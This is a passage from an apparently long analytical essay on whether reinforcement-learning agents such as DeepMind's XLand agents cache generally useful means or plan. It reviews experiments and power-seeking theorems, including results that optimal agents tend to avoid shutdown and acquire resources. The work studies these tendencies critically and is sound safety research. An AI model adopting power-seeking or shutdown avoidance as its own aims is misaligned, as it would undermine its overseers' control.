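Stooke and colleagues measured behavior quantitatively in three other games. They saved a copy of the final-generation agent every ten billion training steps, which gave them 13 versions. In each game, they played every version against every version, including itself, for 1,000 episodes in each of the 169 pairings. These versions had never played each other in training, where the co-players came from earlier generations.

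Each pairing of agent versions played hide and seek once in each of 1,000 test worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and training did not make them forget what earlier versions could do. The researchers also calculated a Nash equilibrium, a choice of hiders and seekers that neither side would gain by changing alone. As they added later versions to the pool, the best hider was at first always the newest version, while the best seeker was still the earliest. This pattern then reversed several times. The versions were not training against each other, so the researchers conclude that the agents must have picked up the skills behind this apparent arms race in other parts of XLand.

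Hide and seek was not among the training games, but an agent in training might have had the seeker's goal of seeing the other player while that player pursued a different goal. Later versions of the agent may also have played better because they moved more skillfully. The result is good evidence that training on other games improves play in hide and seek, but not that hiding and seeking are useful means to many different goals, since this game rewards them directly.

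The second game tests whether agents avoid conflict. One agent earns reward for having either the purple or the yellow sphere on the orange floor, while the other needs the yellow sphere on the gray floor. The first agent can avoid conflict by choosing purple. Later versions did this more often when they played against copies of themselves, although it brought no clear gain in score. The earliest version did not avoid conflict, and its score fell as its opponents became better trained.

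According to the appendix, this game used only one world, although the main text says that every pairing in these experiments played in 1,000 different worlds. The researchers wanted both spheres at equal distances and all the target floors in view from the start, so that neither distance nor searching could influence the choice. The thousand episodes therefore measure the agent's behavior precisely in that world but don't show what it would do in others. Since purple was always the peaceful choice, an agent that simply preferred purple spheres, or the side of the room where the purple sphere was, would also appear to avoid conflict. Swapping the colors and positions would help separate these explanations. Another test would be to replace the other player with one that never moves, since an agent that still chose purple just as often would not be doing so to avoid conflict.

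One of the hand-written tasks also provides evidence against a general tendency to avoid conflict. In a game modeled on rock-paper-scissors, an agent earns reward for holding a sphere of one of three colors unless its opponent holds one that counters it. The opponent always goes for the yellow sphere, which the agent could counter without a struggle by holding the purple one. The final agent instead steals the yellow sphere and keeps it while the opponent tries to get it back. Stooke and colleagues note that neither the fourth-generation agent nor the final one specifically goes for purple.

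The third game is a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both lose out if both try to dominate. Each pairing again played in 1,000 test worlds. Later versions cooperated more against copies of themselves, while agents dominated more against versions from early in training. The researchers suggest that it may be harder to cooperate with a weak player because cooperation takes two capable ones.

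The way they built Chicken out of XLand goals matters for what this result means. Their payoffs count how many goal options are open to a player, given what the other player does:

| Player's choice | Goal options open if the other cooperates | Goal options open if the other dominates | Highest reward per step in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Dominate | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

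An XLand reward can't exceed 1 per step, however many options are satisfied, so having two options for dominating doesn't double the reward, though it can make success easier to reach. A cooperating player can earn the full reward whatever the other player does, while a dominating player risks getting nothing. Cooperation may therefore have grown only because agents learned the safer way to score, so its growth is weak evidence of any social tendency.

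The goals may also explain why the agent dominated weak players. The cooperative option requires, among other things, that the opponent sees the yellow pyramid. Each dominating option requires that the agent sees the pyramid and the opponent does not. A poorly trained opponent that never sees the pyramid therefore rules out the cooperative option and meets part of each dominating one. If the researchers classified episodes by which option came true, an agent could count as dominating its opponent without doing anything to it.

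### Where the agent did not experiment

The agent appears never to have earned any reward in six of the 42 hand-written tasks. In three of the six, it could not walk directly to the object it needed. These were the climbing task, the harder gap task, and a task where it could see a cube but had no direct route to it. It did earn reward in a task similar to the cube task, where it had to reach a floor instead.

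The other three tasks the agent failed all require it to get another player to go somewhere. In two of them, the goal is to have the other player on a particular floor, and that player follows the agent, so the agent only needs to walk to the floor and let the other player catch up. In the third, the agent has to bring another player near a set of objects.

Stooke and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to lead a follower to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another player wants or will do. The agent can't see the follower's goal, so they argue that it could succeed only by experimenting with the follower's behavior, which it does not do. It could also have succeeded by chance, by wandering onto the right floor with the follower close behind, but apparently it never did.

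The agent's experimentation in the three-cube puzzle doesn't extend to other players. It tries new arrangements of objects when one doesn't work, but when a player is in the wrong place, it doesn't vary its own movements to see how the player responds. A planner that understood why experimenting is useful might be expected to use the same strategy in both cases. But it would also need to realize that players respond to what it does, so the failure could mean either that the agent's experimenting is a stored habit or that it lacks this knowledge about players.

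The agent's training probably gave it little practice at influencing other players. Most of the test tasks that were impossible even for a human required influencing another player, and dynamic task generation may have dropped such tasks from training as too hard. The agent could learn the skill, however. After another 100 million steps of training on the easier of the two follower tasks, it consistently led the other player to the target floor.

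### Gathering objects and keeping options open

Two other behaviors would be especially interesting because they come closest to the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expected of advanced AI. One is gathering useful objects before they are needed, which would be a small-scale version of acquiring resources. The other is keeping options open by preferring states from which many different outcomes can still be reached. Neither the paper by Stooke and colleagues, including its appendices, nor DeepMind's shorter account reports either behavior as a general tendency of the agents.

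The XLand examples of agents gathering objects don't show gathering as a convergent means, one that is useful for many different goals. The agent earns reward in a hand-written task called "Catch Em All", where two players have to bring five particular objects together from all over the world, but gathering is the goal of that task, just as it is part of the goal in the three-cube puzzle. DeepMind also says that agents use objects to retrieve other objects, but that is a way of reaching an object the agent's goal already requires. Evidence of gathering as a convergent means would be an agent that collects objects its current goal doesn't mention, or that brings ramp-building material to a ledge before it has found out whether it needs a ramp.

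Confusion about whether XLand agents keep their options open probably comes from the word "option". XLand's goal options are alternatives that the designers wrote into the goal. In the everyday sense, keeping options open means avoiding actions that would rule out future possibilities. So a report that agents evaluate their options and switch between them does not mean that they try to preserve future possibilities.

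An agent can choose between the options in its goal without keeping its future options open. Suppose, in an invented task, that the goal is to hold the purple sphere or the yellow sphere. The purple sphere lies on open ground, and the yellow one lies equally close at the bottom of a pit with no way out. An agent that jumps into the pit and grabs the yellow sphere gets the same reward as it would with the purple one, but it gives up nearly everything else it could have done. An agent that keeps its options open would take the purple sphere. It would stay out of the pit even if its goal had only one option and could be satisfied equally well in either place.

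The episode with the black pyramid gives no sign that the agent picked up the pyramid to keep its options open. Picking it up left the agent able to pursue two of its three goal options, since both involved the pyramid. But the agent was heading for the orange floor at the time, and that option required the pyramid anyway. A test for this behavior would need two equally good ways of pursuing one option, only one of which left the others available.

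The gap tasks come closest to testing whether the agents avoid closing off possibilities. The agent has to get near an object on the far side of a chasm, which it can do only by building a ramp across. If it falls in, it can't get out. The agents fell in and stayed there, earning no reward. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they can't get trapped, because the training worlds had no inescapable places.

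"Assume" may overstate what the agents learned. Some training worlds had narrow paths that an agent could easily slip off, and a fall only lost it time. Training under these conditions wouldn't teach an agent to slow down at an edge, whether or not anything in its network represents the idea that traps don't exist. The researchers also don't say whether the agents walked into the chasm, slipped, or fell while trying to cross. A slip would be stronger evidence of clumsiness than of what the agents expected.

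The result is still evidence against a general habit of keeping options open. Falling into the chasm removes nearly all of the agent's options, and an agent with this habit should at least be wary of a drop with no visible way back up. But the result doesn't show that training on many tasks can't produce the habit, because caution about traps would never have helped the agent in XLand. To find out whether it can, researchers would have to put traps in some of the training worlds and then test the agents on new kinds of trap.

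## Why might a wider range of tasks lead an agent to cache generally useful means?

In tasks they had never trained on, the XLand agents kept moving objects around, sometimes until they met their goal. One possible explanation is that training on many tasks stores such steps in an agent's weights because they are repeatedly useful. Most of this explanation is plausible, but it depends more on what the tasks share than on how much they vary. There is also a serious argument that varied tasks push an agent toward planning instead.

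### The argument, premise by premise

1. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the agent expected.
2. Across a varied set of tasks, a step that helps in only one task rarely gets this reinforcement, while a step that helps in most tasks gets it constantly.
3. The agent uses the same weights in every task, so what it learns in one task affects what it does in the others.
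4. For a step that nearly always helps, it is easier to store the step than to learn how to work out, task by task, that it would help.
5. Therefore, training on many tasks gives the agent stored dispositions to take widely useful steps, and it also takes them in new tasks.

Suppose a grid agent trains on 1,000 equally common tasks. Turning left at the green pillar helps in one of them, and picking up the key helps in 600. Over a million episodes, training has about 1,000 occasions to reinforce the turn and about 600,000 to reinforce picking up the key. In the other 999 tasks, turning left at the pillar wastes time, so training also discourages it. The habit of turning left will probably disappear unless the network learns to recognize the one task where it helps.

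"Constantly" is true mainly early in training. Once the agent routinely picks up the key, its value function predicts the resulting reward, so the reward is no longer higher than predicted. From then on, training mostly corrects lapses. An agent that forgets the key does worse than predicted in 600 of the 1,000 tasks, which maintains the habit.

The premise about reinforcement is almost simple arithmetic, but it depends on how often a behavior helps rather than on how varied the tasks are. In the million coin hunts behind locked doors, the key already helps every time, so adding other goals can't make it useful more often and may make it useful less often.

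The premise about shared weights is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because a goal-conditioned agent can store different responses for different goals in the same weights. The most doubtful premise is that storing a step is easier than working it out, since that depends on how many different answers the agent would have to store.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion concerns only caching, not intrinsic value.

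### What wider training removes and what it leaves

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to the goals an agent learns. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward, other things being equal. Some of these correlations are accidents of the training tasks. In one experiment they describe, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could no longer use.

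Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many correlations of this kind. Suppose an agent is trained only in a grid house where the coin is always in a yellow room behind a locked door. It might learn to head for yellow rooms, to fetch keys, or both. If the designers add 99 houses where the coin is behind a locked door in a room of another color, heading for yellow rooms will rarely lead the agent to the coin, but fetching keys will be as useful as before.

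They add that some correlations may survive. For example, many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training might keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to humans, who evolved goals such as social approval because these correlated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment.

Ngo and colleagues list resource acquisition among "spurious" correlations, but unlike the yellow room, resources correlate with reward because they help to produce it. More variety won't remove that correlation unless it includes enough tasks in which the resources are useless or take too much effort to get. Training on a wider range of tasks could therefore filter out accidental cues and leave widely useful means. Variety matters here separately from the number of tasks, since a million copies of the yellow-room task wouldn't remove any accidental cues.

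The filter is a hypothesis that Ngo and colleagues propose in a position paper. They report no experiment in which an agent's other learned goals fade while resource acquisition survives. Their claim is also stronger than the caching argument requires. They have in mind an agent that predicts which actions will bring it resources and chooses those actions, which is closer to valuing resources for their own sake than to having a habit of picking them up.

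The philosopher David Thorstad is more optimistic about breadth. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that as systems become more capable and meet a broader range of environments, they become less likely to learn the wrong goal, much as humans do. He points out that many examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about collecting keys without opening chests, and it answered that the strategy was counterproductive.

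A model's ability to explain why a strategy is bad is only weak evidence of what a trained agent would do. But Thorstad's view of breadth is compatible with that of Ngo and colleagues, because wider training could make mistaken goals rarer overall while making those that remain more likely to involve things that are useful almost everywhere.

### What a cache stores if it ignores the goal

We can make the argument more precise by asking what number a cache would hold if it took no account of the current goal. Suppose that part of an agent's network stores a single value v for a state s, whatever the agent's goal is. During training, goal g comes up with probability p(g), and under that goal the state is really worth V_g(s). The average squared error of the stored value is

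E(v) = Σ p(g) [V_g(s) − v]²,

where the sum runs over all training goals. To find the v with the smallest error, take the derivative and set it to zero:

−2 Σ p(g) [V_g(s) − v] = 0.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

v = Σ p(g) V_g(s).

The best single estimate of a state's value is therefore its average over the training goals. The ordinary update rule for value functions moves the estimate a little toward the latest outcome after each experience, so the estimate eventually fluctuates around this average.

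This average is closely related to a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed to study convergent means. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. V\*_R(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for R. Their measure, POWER, is

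POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*_R(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't influence the reward for being there. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Rearranging the formula gives

average of V\*_R(s) = average of R(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s).

The left-hand side is what a goal-blind cache would store if the agent acted optimally for each training goal. So the stored value is POWER times a constant, plus a term for the state's average reward. If all states have the same average reward, the cache ranks them exactly by POWER.

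Turner and colleagues use a small example to show why options raise POWER. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In one state, a dead end, the agent stays forever and receives an average reward of 1/2 per step. In another state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there. It can settle in the better of the two, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. POWER is therefore 1/2 at the dead end and 2/3 at the state with a choice. With γ = 0.9, their average optimal values are 5 and 6.5, so a goal-blind cache would assign a higher value to the state with a choice.

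The cache doesn't need to represent options or power to do this. It needs only to average the values that training supplies.

### Ten goals and two states

To see how such a cache would behave, suppose an agent trains on ten equally common goals and must choose between two states. State A is worth 0.8 for seven of the goals and nothing for the other three. State B is worth 1 for those three and nothing for the rest.

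| | Value for each of the seven goals | Value for each of the three goals | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
| State B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Best state for the current goal | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |

The goal-blind cache stores 0.56 for A and 0.30 for B, so the agent always goes to A, even when its goal makes A worthless. It scores 0.56 on average, while an agent that takes its goal into account scores 0.86. Training will therefore tend to make the network use the goal if it can.

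This pressure weakens as A becomes useful for more goals. If A helped with 99 goals out of 100, the goal-blind agent would score 0.792 and the goal-using agent 0.802. A network would gain only 0.01 by learning to recognize the exception, so the stored preference for A could last through much of training. If A helped with only five goals out of ten, always choosing A would average 0.40 and always choosing B would average 0.50, so the agent would store a preference for B instead.

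Multiplying the number of goals by 100 while keeping the proportions the same changes none of these figures. Whether the agent caches A depends on the share of goals that A serves and how much A is worth for each.

That second factor can outweigh the first. Suppose A is worth only 0.4 for each of its seven goals. Its average falls to 0.28, below B's 0.30, so the cache now ranks B higher even though B is useless for most goals. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't determine a step's stored value. A step that rarely helps can still have a high stored value if it helps a lot when it does.

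The calculation also assumes that the agent visits each state about equally often under every goal. An agent that already uses its goal to choose where to go would visit A only under the seven goals and B only under the three. A goal-blind value learned from those visits would be 0.8 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the ranking. The link to POWER therefore holds best early in training, when the agent visits states regardless of its goal. But the agent doesn't yet act optimally then, so the values it averages are not the optimal values in Turner and colleagues' definition.

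XLand's final agents were not goal-blind in this sense, because their network estimated future reward separately for the whole goal and for each goal option. But a network can ignore part of the goal and treat similar goals alike. The same derivation then applies within that group of goals, and the value the network stores is the group's average. When the agent receives a goal unlike any it has trained on, using the average over familiar goals may be the best it can do. A preference for widely useful states could therefore appear in new tasks even if the agent uses its goal well in familiar ones.

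### Why varied tasks might favor planning

Research on mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for good solutions, contains the opposite argument, that a wider range of tasks favors planning over caching. Planning is a kind of search in which an agent considers possible courses of action and picks the best. According to this argument, the more tasks differ from one another, the less useful stored answers are, and the more an agent gains from working out an answer when it needs one.

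A toy model makes the trade-off explicit. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of policies still under consideration in half. Training supplies P bits in total, and the agent faces N different tasks. The agent can carry out x bits of search itself while performing a task, but training must spend f(x) bits to build a network that can do so. Whatever is left goes into tuning the agent's stored responses. Each task then receives

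x + (P − f(x))/N.

The model divides the stored tuning by N on the assumption that every task needs a completely different policy. It leaves x undivided because the agent can direct its whole search at its current task.

If P = 1,000, f(x) = 10x and N = 100, training without search gives each task 1,000/100 = 10 bits. Putting all of P into search instead makes x = 100, so each task gets 100 bits, ten times as many. With this f(x), search gives each task more bits whenever there are more than ten tasks, and each further task makes stored answers less valuable.

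Biological evolution is a loose parallel, since organisms had to cope with a huge variety of circumstances. Organisms without nervous systems, such as plants, evolved fairly simple responses. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behavior on the spot. Daw and colleagues' rats also fit the pattern to some extent, because a second action with its own reward kept them sensitive to outcomes even after long training.

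A general method can also be simpler than a memorized solution. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, while a program that finds its way through any maze is fairly short. If training favors simple solutions, it might produce the program rather than the list, perhaps even when the agent sees only one maze.

The forum essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* challenges this reasoning on the grounds that a short program can take a very long time to run. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, works on a network of fixed size. The network has limited computation and memory for each decision, and whatever it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better direct response. The essay argues that training under these conditions may well produce a loose collection of rules of thumb.

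This objection matters for an agent that has to act at every time step, as XLand's did. But the essay acknowledges limits to it. In tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, there may be no good rule of thumb, so search may still work better. The essay also defines search so narrowly that a human who weighs a few dozen possibilities is barely searching. The researcher John Wentworth replied that some rules of thumb are useful for search on a very wide range of problems. Another commenter expected networks to learn many rules of thumb along with a more efficient search that uses them.

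None of this is experimental evidence, and according to the essay, nobody really knows what kind of program gradient descent favors in realistic environments. The essay does describe a factor that the toy model leaves out, which is the computation needed to run a search once training has built it.

### When tasks have something in common

The toy model assumes that tuning for one task does not help with the others. This assumption fits XLand poorly, because every task there had the same controls, physics and gadgets. It also rules out convergent means from the start.

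The assumption is easy to relax. Suppose that a share c of the stored tuning helps in every task, while the rest still has to be divided among them. Then c + (1 − c)/N replaces 1/N, and each task receives

x + (P − f(x)) × [c + (1 − c)/N].

The costs are the same as before, with P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x.

| Shared part of tuning, c | Number of tasks, N | Bits per task with no search | Bits per task with full search | Better choice |
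|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | Search |
| 0.05 | 100 | 59.5 | 100 | Search |
| 0.2 | 100 | 208 | 100 | Caching |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 100 | Search |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | about 200 | 100 | Caching |

With 100 tasks, caching becomes the better option at c = 1/11, or about 9%. With a million tasks, the threshold is almost exactly 10%. Once there are many tasks, adding more hardly changes the threshold, and the outcome depends on how much the tasks share. The 10% figure has no special significance, since it follows from an invented number for the resources needed to build search. If search needed fewer resources, tasks would have to share more before caching became the better option.

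The all-or-nothing results come from assuming that every bit of search takes the same number of training bits to build. If each further bit takes more than the last, the best solution can combine search with stored responses. With f(x) = x²/10, c = 0.2 and 100 tasks, the best value of x is about 24, so training uses about 58 of its 1,000 bits on search and the rest on stored responses. An agent of this kind might plan a few steps ahead and rely on stored values beyond that.

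Shared tuning also includes many things other than convergent means, such as recognizing a cube or walking up a ramp. These skills help in many tasks, and an agent has to learn them whether or not it plans. So a high c makes it more likely that stored knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't establish that the agent stores the decision to fetch a key.

Structure shared across tasks may even favor search. Chess, Go and shogi each have a vast number of positions, but looking ahead through possible moves works well in all of them. In the toy model, the effort of learning such a procedure is part of f(x), and the procedure then serves every task. Common structure therefore favors caching only when the tasks share answers, such as "fetch the key", and planning keeps its advantage when they share only a method for finding answers.

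### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about convergent means, but these do not directly support the caching argument. The theorems concern how an agent behaves if it acts optimally, in environments with finitely many states. The main results rest on counting how many ways of assigning rewards to states would make a given action optimal.

Suppose an agent can go left to a single room or right to a corridor with two rooms, and must then stay in one room forever. The three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal for most reward assignments, even if the agent has no interest in having options for their own sake.

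The theorems generalize this counting argument. If the possibilities after one action include a copy of the possibilities after another, with different states playing the same roles, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. Another theorem shows that, for most rearrangements, agents that optimize only long-run average reward end up in larger sets of possible final situations. These agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them in one state forever.

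Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to learned policies but do not prove this in this work. They also acknowledge that counting rearrangements equally leaves out what is known about an agent's rewards, which designers usually choose with some care.

The theorems apply equally to caching and planning, because an agent that computes the best action from scratch takes the same action as one that looks it up. They are therefore evidence that convergent means exist in many environments, but they don't show how an agent would come to use them. The link to caching comes from the averaging argument, which applies only if the network at least partly ignores the goal.

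In some environments, moving to a state with high POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on a state's mean value across reward functions, so a few very high values can raise it, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median. The same mismatch appears in the example of the ten goals when A is worth only 0.4, since B has the higher average value but A is better for most goals.

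Another of their results gives a formal reason why XLand's training could teach agents little about keeping options open. If an agent can always move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. XLand's agents could get from any place in the playable area to any other, so neighboring places would have had nearly the same POWER. The comparison is rough because XLand also had other players and a time limit.

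### From optimal agents to trained ones

A trained agent's goals aren't random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains all reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that runs to the end might have learned the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level, and the set includes both.

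They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards for these new states were never tested in training, so swapping them around doesn't change whether a goal fits the agent's training behavior.

Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal by assigning it a high reward. If we swap that reward with the reward of another new state that the agent can reach and revisit, the agent does better to continue, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly, whereas shutdown gives its reward only once. With n such states, each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to n goals that favor continuing. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then favor continuing, which is 90% when n is 9.

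Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be chosen at random from the compatible set. The discount factor must be high, rewards can't be negative, and the new situation must be cut off from everything the agent saw in training.

Because of these assumptions, the theorem doesn't support the claim that varied training makes agents cache convergent means. The counting works only because training left the rewards of the new states completely undetermined. A broader task distribution would presumably take the agent through more states, so the theorem would apply in fewer situations. The theorem also describes an agent that acts optimally for its learned goal in an unfamiliar place, which suggests planning more than habit.

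### Useful for which goals?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies power without assuming that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. In his model, agents make a series of choices that lead to final outcomes, each with some utility. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first allows everything the second does and something more. Looking before acting fits this description when it uses no time or resources, because the agent can still ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway. This gives some reason to expect behavior like checking an arrangement before changing it, at least in those cases.

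Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one agents will favor, unless we know something about where their goals come from. His proof compares two kinds of agent. With four possible outcomes, it works as follows:

| | Rule out one outcome, with equal chances for the other three | Raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, with 1/6 for each of the others |
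|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent benefits from being able to avoid its one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent benefits from being able to promote its one good outcome. Neither ability gives every agent more power.

This is less of a problem for predictions about caching than for predictions about unknown future agents. A cache averages over the goals that the agent trained on, which researchers can list or sample. They need to do so because a state that looks powerful in the abstract may have a low stored value if it was useful for few of the training goals. Tarsney's results are more predictive for agents that could gain nearly absolute power over outcomes, since such power would serve almost any goal, but agents in small simulated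 worlds rarely have that opportunity.

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something that would help it reach its goals, though many discussions of convergent means assume it will. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His main target is the much stronger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but his point also applies to a grid agent. A key may be useful in most tasks without the agent having learned to fetch it, either because it never discovered the key or because the detour usually takes too long.

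He also criticizes the practice of counting rearranged rewards. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will tend to go there. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely see that these states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behavior. More generally, he argues that how an agent would act if its values were rearranged tells us little about how it will act on its actual values.

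This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the caching argument, because cached values come from training and don't depend on how many states there are. If no training goal rewards anything in Dreamland, its average value is zero, whether it contains one state or a million. But relying on training also makes the argument less general than the theorems, since we can't use it to predict convergent means until we know which goals the agent trained on, how often they came up, and what helped with them.

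### What should drive caching

On this analysis, recurrence should do most of the work. The locked and open houses make the prediction concrete. Suppose that having the key raises the value of the agent's situation by 0.25 when the door is locked, and that the detour to fetch it lowers the value by 0.05 when the door is open. If the agent can't tell in advance which doors are locked, the average benefit of fetching the key is

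0.25q − 0.05(1 − q),

where q is the share of tasks with a locked door that matters. In the house where the key helps in 90% of tasks, the benefit is 0.22. In the house where it helps in 5%, the benefit is −0.035. The balance tips at about 17%. The number of goals doesn't appear in the formula, and both houses have the same 200 goals.

If the agent can see whether a door is locked, it can store a more selective rule, such as fetching the key only when the door is locked. Whether it caches a step as a general habit therefore depends on the share of cases in which the step helps, among those the network treats alike. A network that distinguishes situations finely will rely less on broad habits than a coarser one trained on the same tasks.

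A wider range of tasks could itself increase caching or reduce it. Varied tasks can remove accidental cues, so the habits an agent keeps should be more general. But if the tasks also share fewer answers, variety should favor planning over caching.

The clearest test would change how often the key is useful while keeping the goals, worlds and other players as constant as possible. Agents trained on tasks where the key is often useful should make more unnecessary detours for it when the experimenters open an unfamiliar shortcut beside it. If the experimenters instead add goals without changing how often the key is useful, the number of unnecessary detours should change much less, and may even fall.

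## Are the general behaviors cached, or does the agent work them out afresh?

Researchers can test whether an artificial agent acts from habit by changing its goal or making one of its usual steps useless, much as experimenters tested rats by spoiling their food reward. If the agent keeps acting as before, it is probably relying on a stored behavior. If it adapts at once, it may have planned or stored another response that fits the new situation.

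In the XLand study, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through an episode and examined what its network represents. They did not run an experiment that made a generally useful step useless.

### Changing the goal in mid-episode

In training, an XLand agent kept the same goal throughout each episode. For this experiment, the researchers ran the agent on 500 test tasks whose goals consist of a single statement, such as being near a purple cube. Each run lasted one and a half times the normal episode length, and the agent had one goal for the first 450 steps and a different one for the remaining 900. Only the last 900 steps counted toward its score, and the other players stood still throughout. For comparison, the researchers ran the agent again and wiped its memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode were starting.

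The agent that kept its memory and the one that lost it scored almost the same. Stooke and colleagues show this result only in a plot and describe it as robustness to goal changes.

The agent clearly stopped pursuing its old goal. This was partly because the network's memory component is designed to summarize observations without using the goal, so its contents did little to tie the agent to its earlier task.

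The experiment is a weak test of caching. The new goals used the same kinds of statement as the training goals, so switching from "near the purple cube" to "near the black pyramid" may only have made the network look up a different stored response. Wiping the memory also doesn't change the weights, so both versions of the agent had the same stored habits. An agent that threw objects around under every goal would do so with or without its memory, and the two scores would match.

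The result is weak evidence against planning. The agent that kept its memory had spent 450 steps in the world and could have remembered where things were. A planner could use that knowledge to go straight to its new target, so it should score higher than an agent with no memory of the world. The agent's scores were not clearly higher. But the goals were simple and nobody got in the way, so remembering the target's location may have helped little because the target was easy to find anyway.

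A more informative experiment would keep the goal the same and change how useful the agent's current method is. For example, if the agent is throwing objects around because no ramp leads to the floor it needs, the experimenters could lower a ramp in front of it. XLand's terrain never moves during training, so the change would be new to the agent. If the agent saw the ramp and kept throwing objects, it would be acting from habit. Walking straight up the ramp would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have planned to do so or might have a stored rule for ramps.

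### Do the agent's estimates fit together?

The XLand network's estimate for a whole goal should never be lower than its highest estimate for any single option within that goal. Estimates of 400 for one option, 250 for another and 390 for the whole goal would break this rule. Training encourages estimates that follow the rule but does not guarantee them. Stooke and colleagues call an agent value consistent when its estimates follow the rule, and they found that this happened about 90% of the time for goals with two or three options. They left out goals with one option, where the rule holds automatically.

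The estimates for separate options show that the network doesn't just assign each situation one value regardless of the goal, but they don't show how it produces those estimates. Daw and colleagues used "cached value" to mean a single number that forecasts future reward, and a network could store many such numbers that are consistent with one another. The violations don't count against planning either, since a planner with an imperfect model or too little time would also make inconsistent estimates. The 90% figure mostly measures how well training imposed a relation that the designers wanted.

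### What the agent keeps track of

Over 30,000 episodes of test tasks, the researchers also recorded activity in the network's memory, in the part that encodes the goal, and in the part that combines the two. For each, they fitted a Kohonen network, which arranges complicated data on a flat map so that similar states lie close together. They then checked whether they could guess a given fact about the agent's situation from a state's position on the map alone.

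A fact counted as represented if these guesses reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on states where the fact is true and one on states where it is false. This keeps a useless guess from scoring well. If an agent is in a rewarding state 10% of the time, always guessing "not rewarding" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

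| Fact about the agent's situation | Represented? |
|---|---|
| It is in a rewarding state | Yes |
| It is in a rewarding state and correctly predicts the statements that make it so | Yes |
| It is holding an object | Yes, in the memory and the combined part |
| It has one statement left to make true, or several | Yes, most distinctly in the part that encodes the goal |
| How many options its goal has | Yes, but only in the part that encodes the goal |
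| Whether each relation in the whole goal holds, including those for other options | No |

The network represents rewarding states, which makes it somewhat more believable that the agent stopped shuffling the three cubes because it recognized success. However, its internal state in that episode looked different.

The missing information in the last row is more relevant to planning. Suppose the agent can meet its goal either by holding the sphere near the cube or by getting the pyramid onto the orange floor. While it carries the sphere, its network apparently doesn't keep an accurate record of where the pyramid is. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent understands the world well but attends mainly to what matters for the option it is pursuing. An agent that kept comparing detailed plans for every option would also need to know the pyramid's position.

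This doesn't rule out planning within the chosen option. A person who has decided on a restaurant can plan the route without checking whether the other restaurants are still open. The criterion may also be too demanding, if it counts an agent that tracks most of the relations as tracking none. And the network must receive some information about other options, because its estimate for the sphere option jumped when the agent glimpsed the yellow sphere on the way to the orange floor.

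These analyses find what the network's activity is correlated with. To show that the agent uses a piece of information, researchers must change it inside the network and see whether the behavior changes accordingly. Several teams have done this with agents that play a much simpler game.

### Planning without a built-in model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they didn't give it a simulator of the game to plan with or build one into its design. The network runs its internal state through three layers three times before each move.

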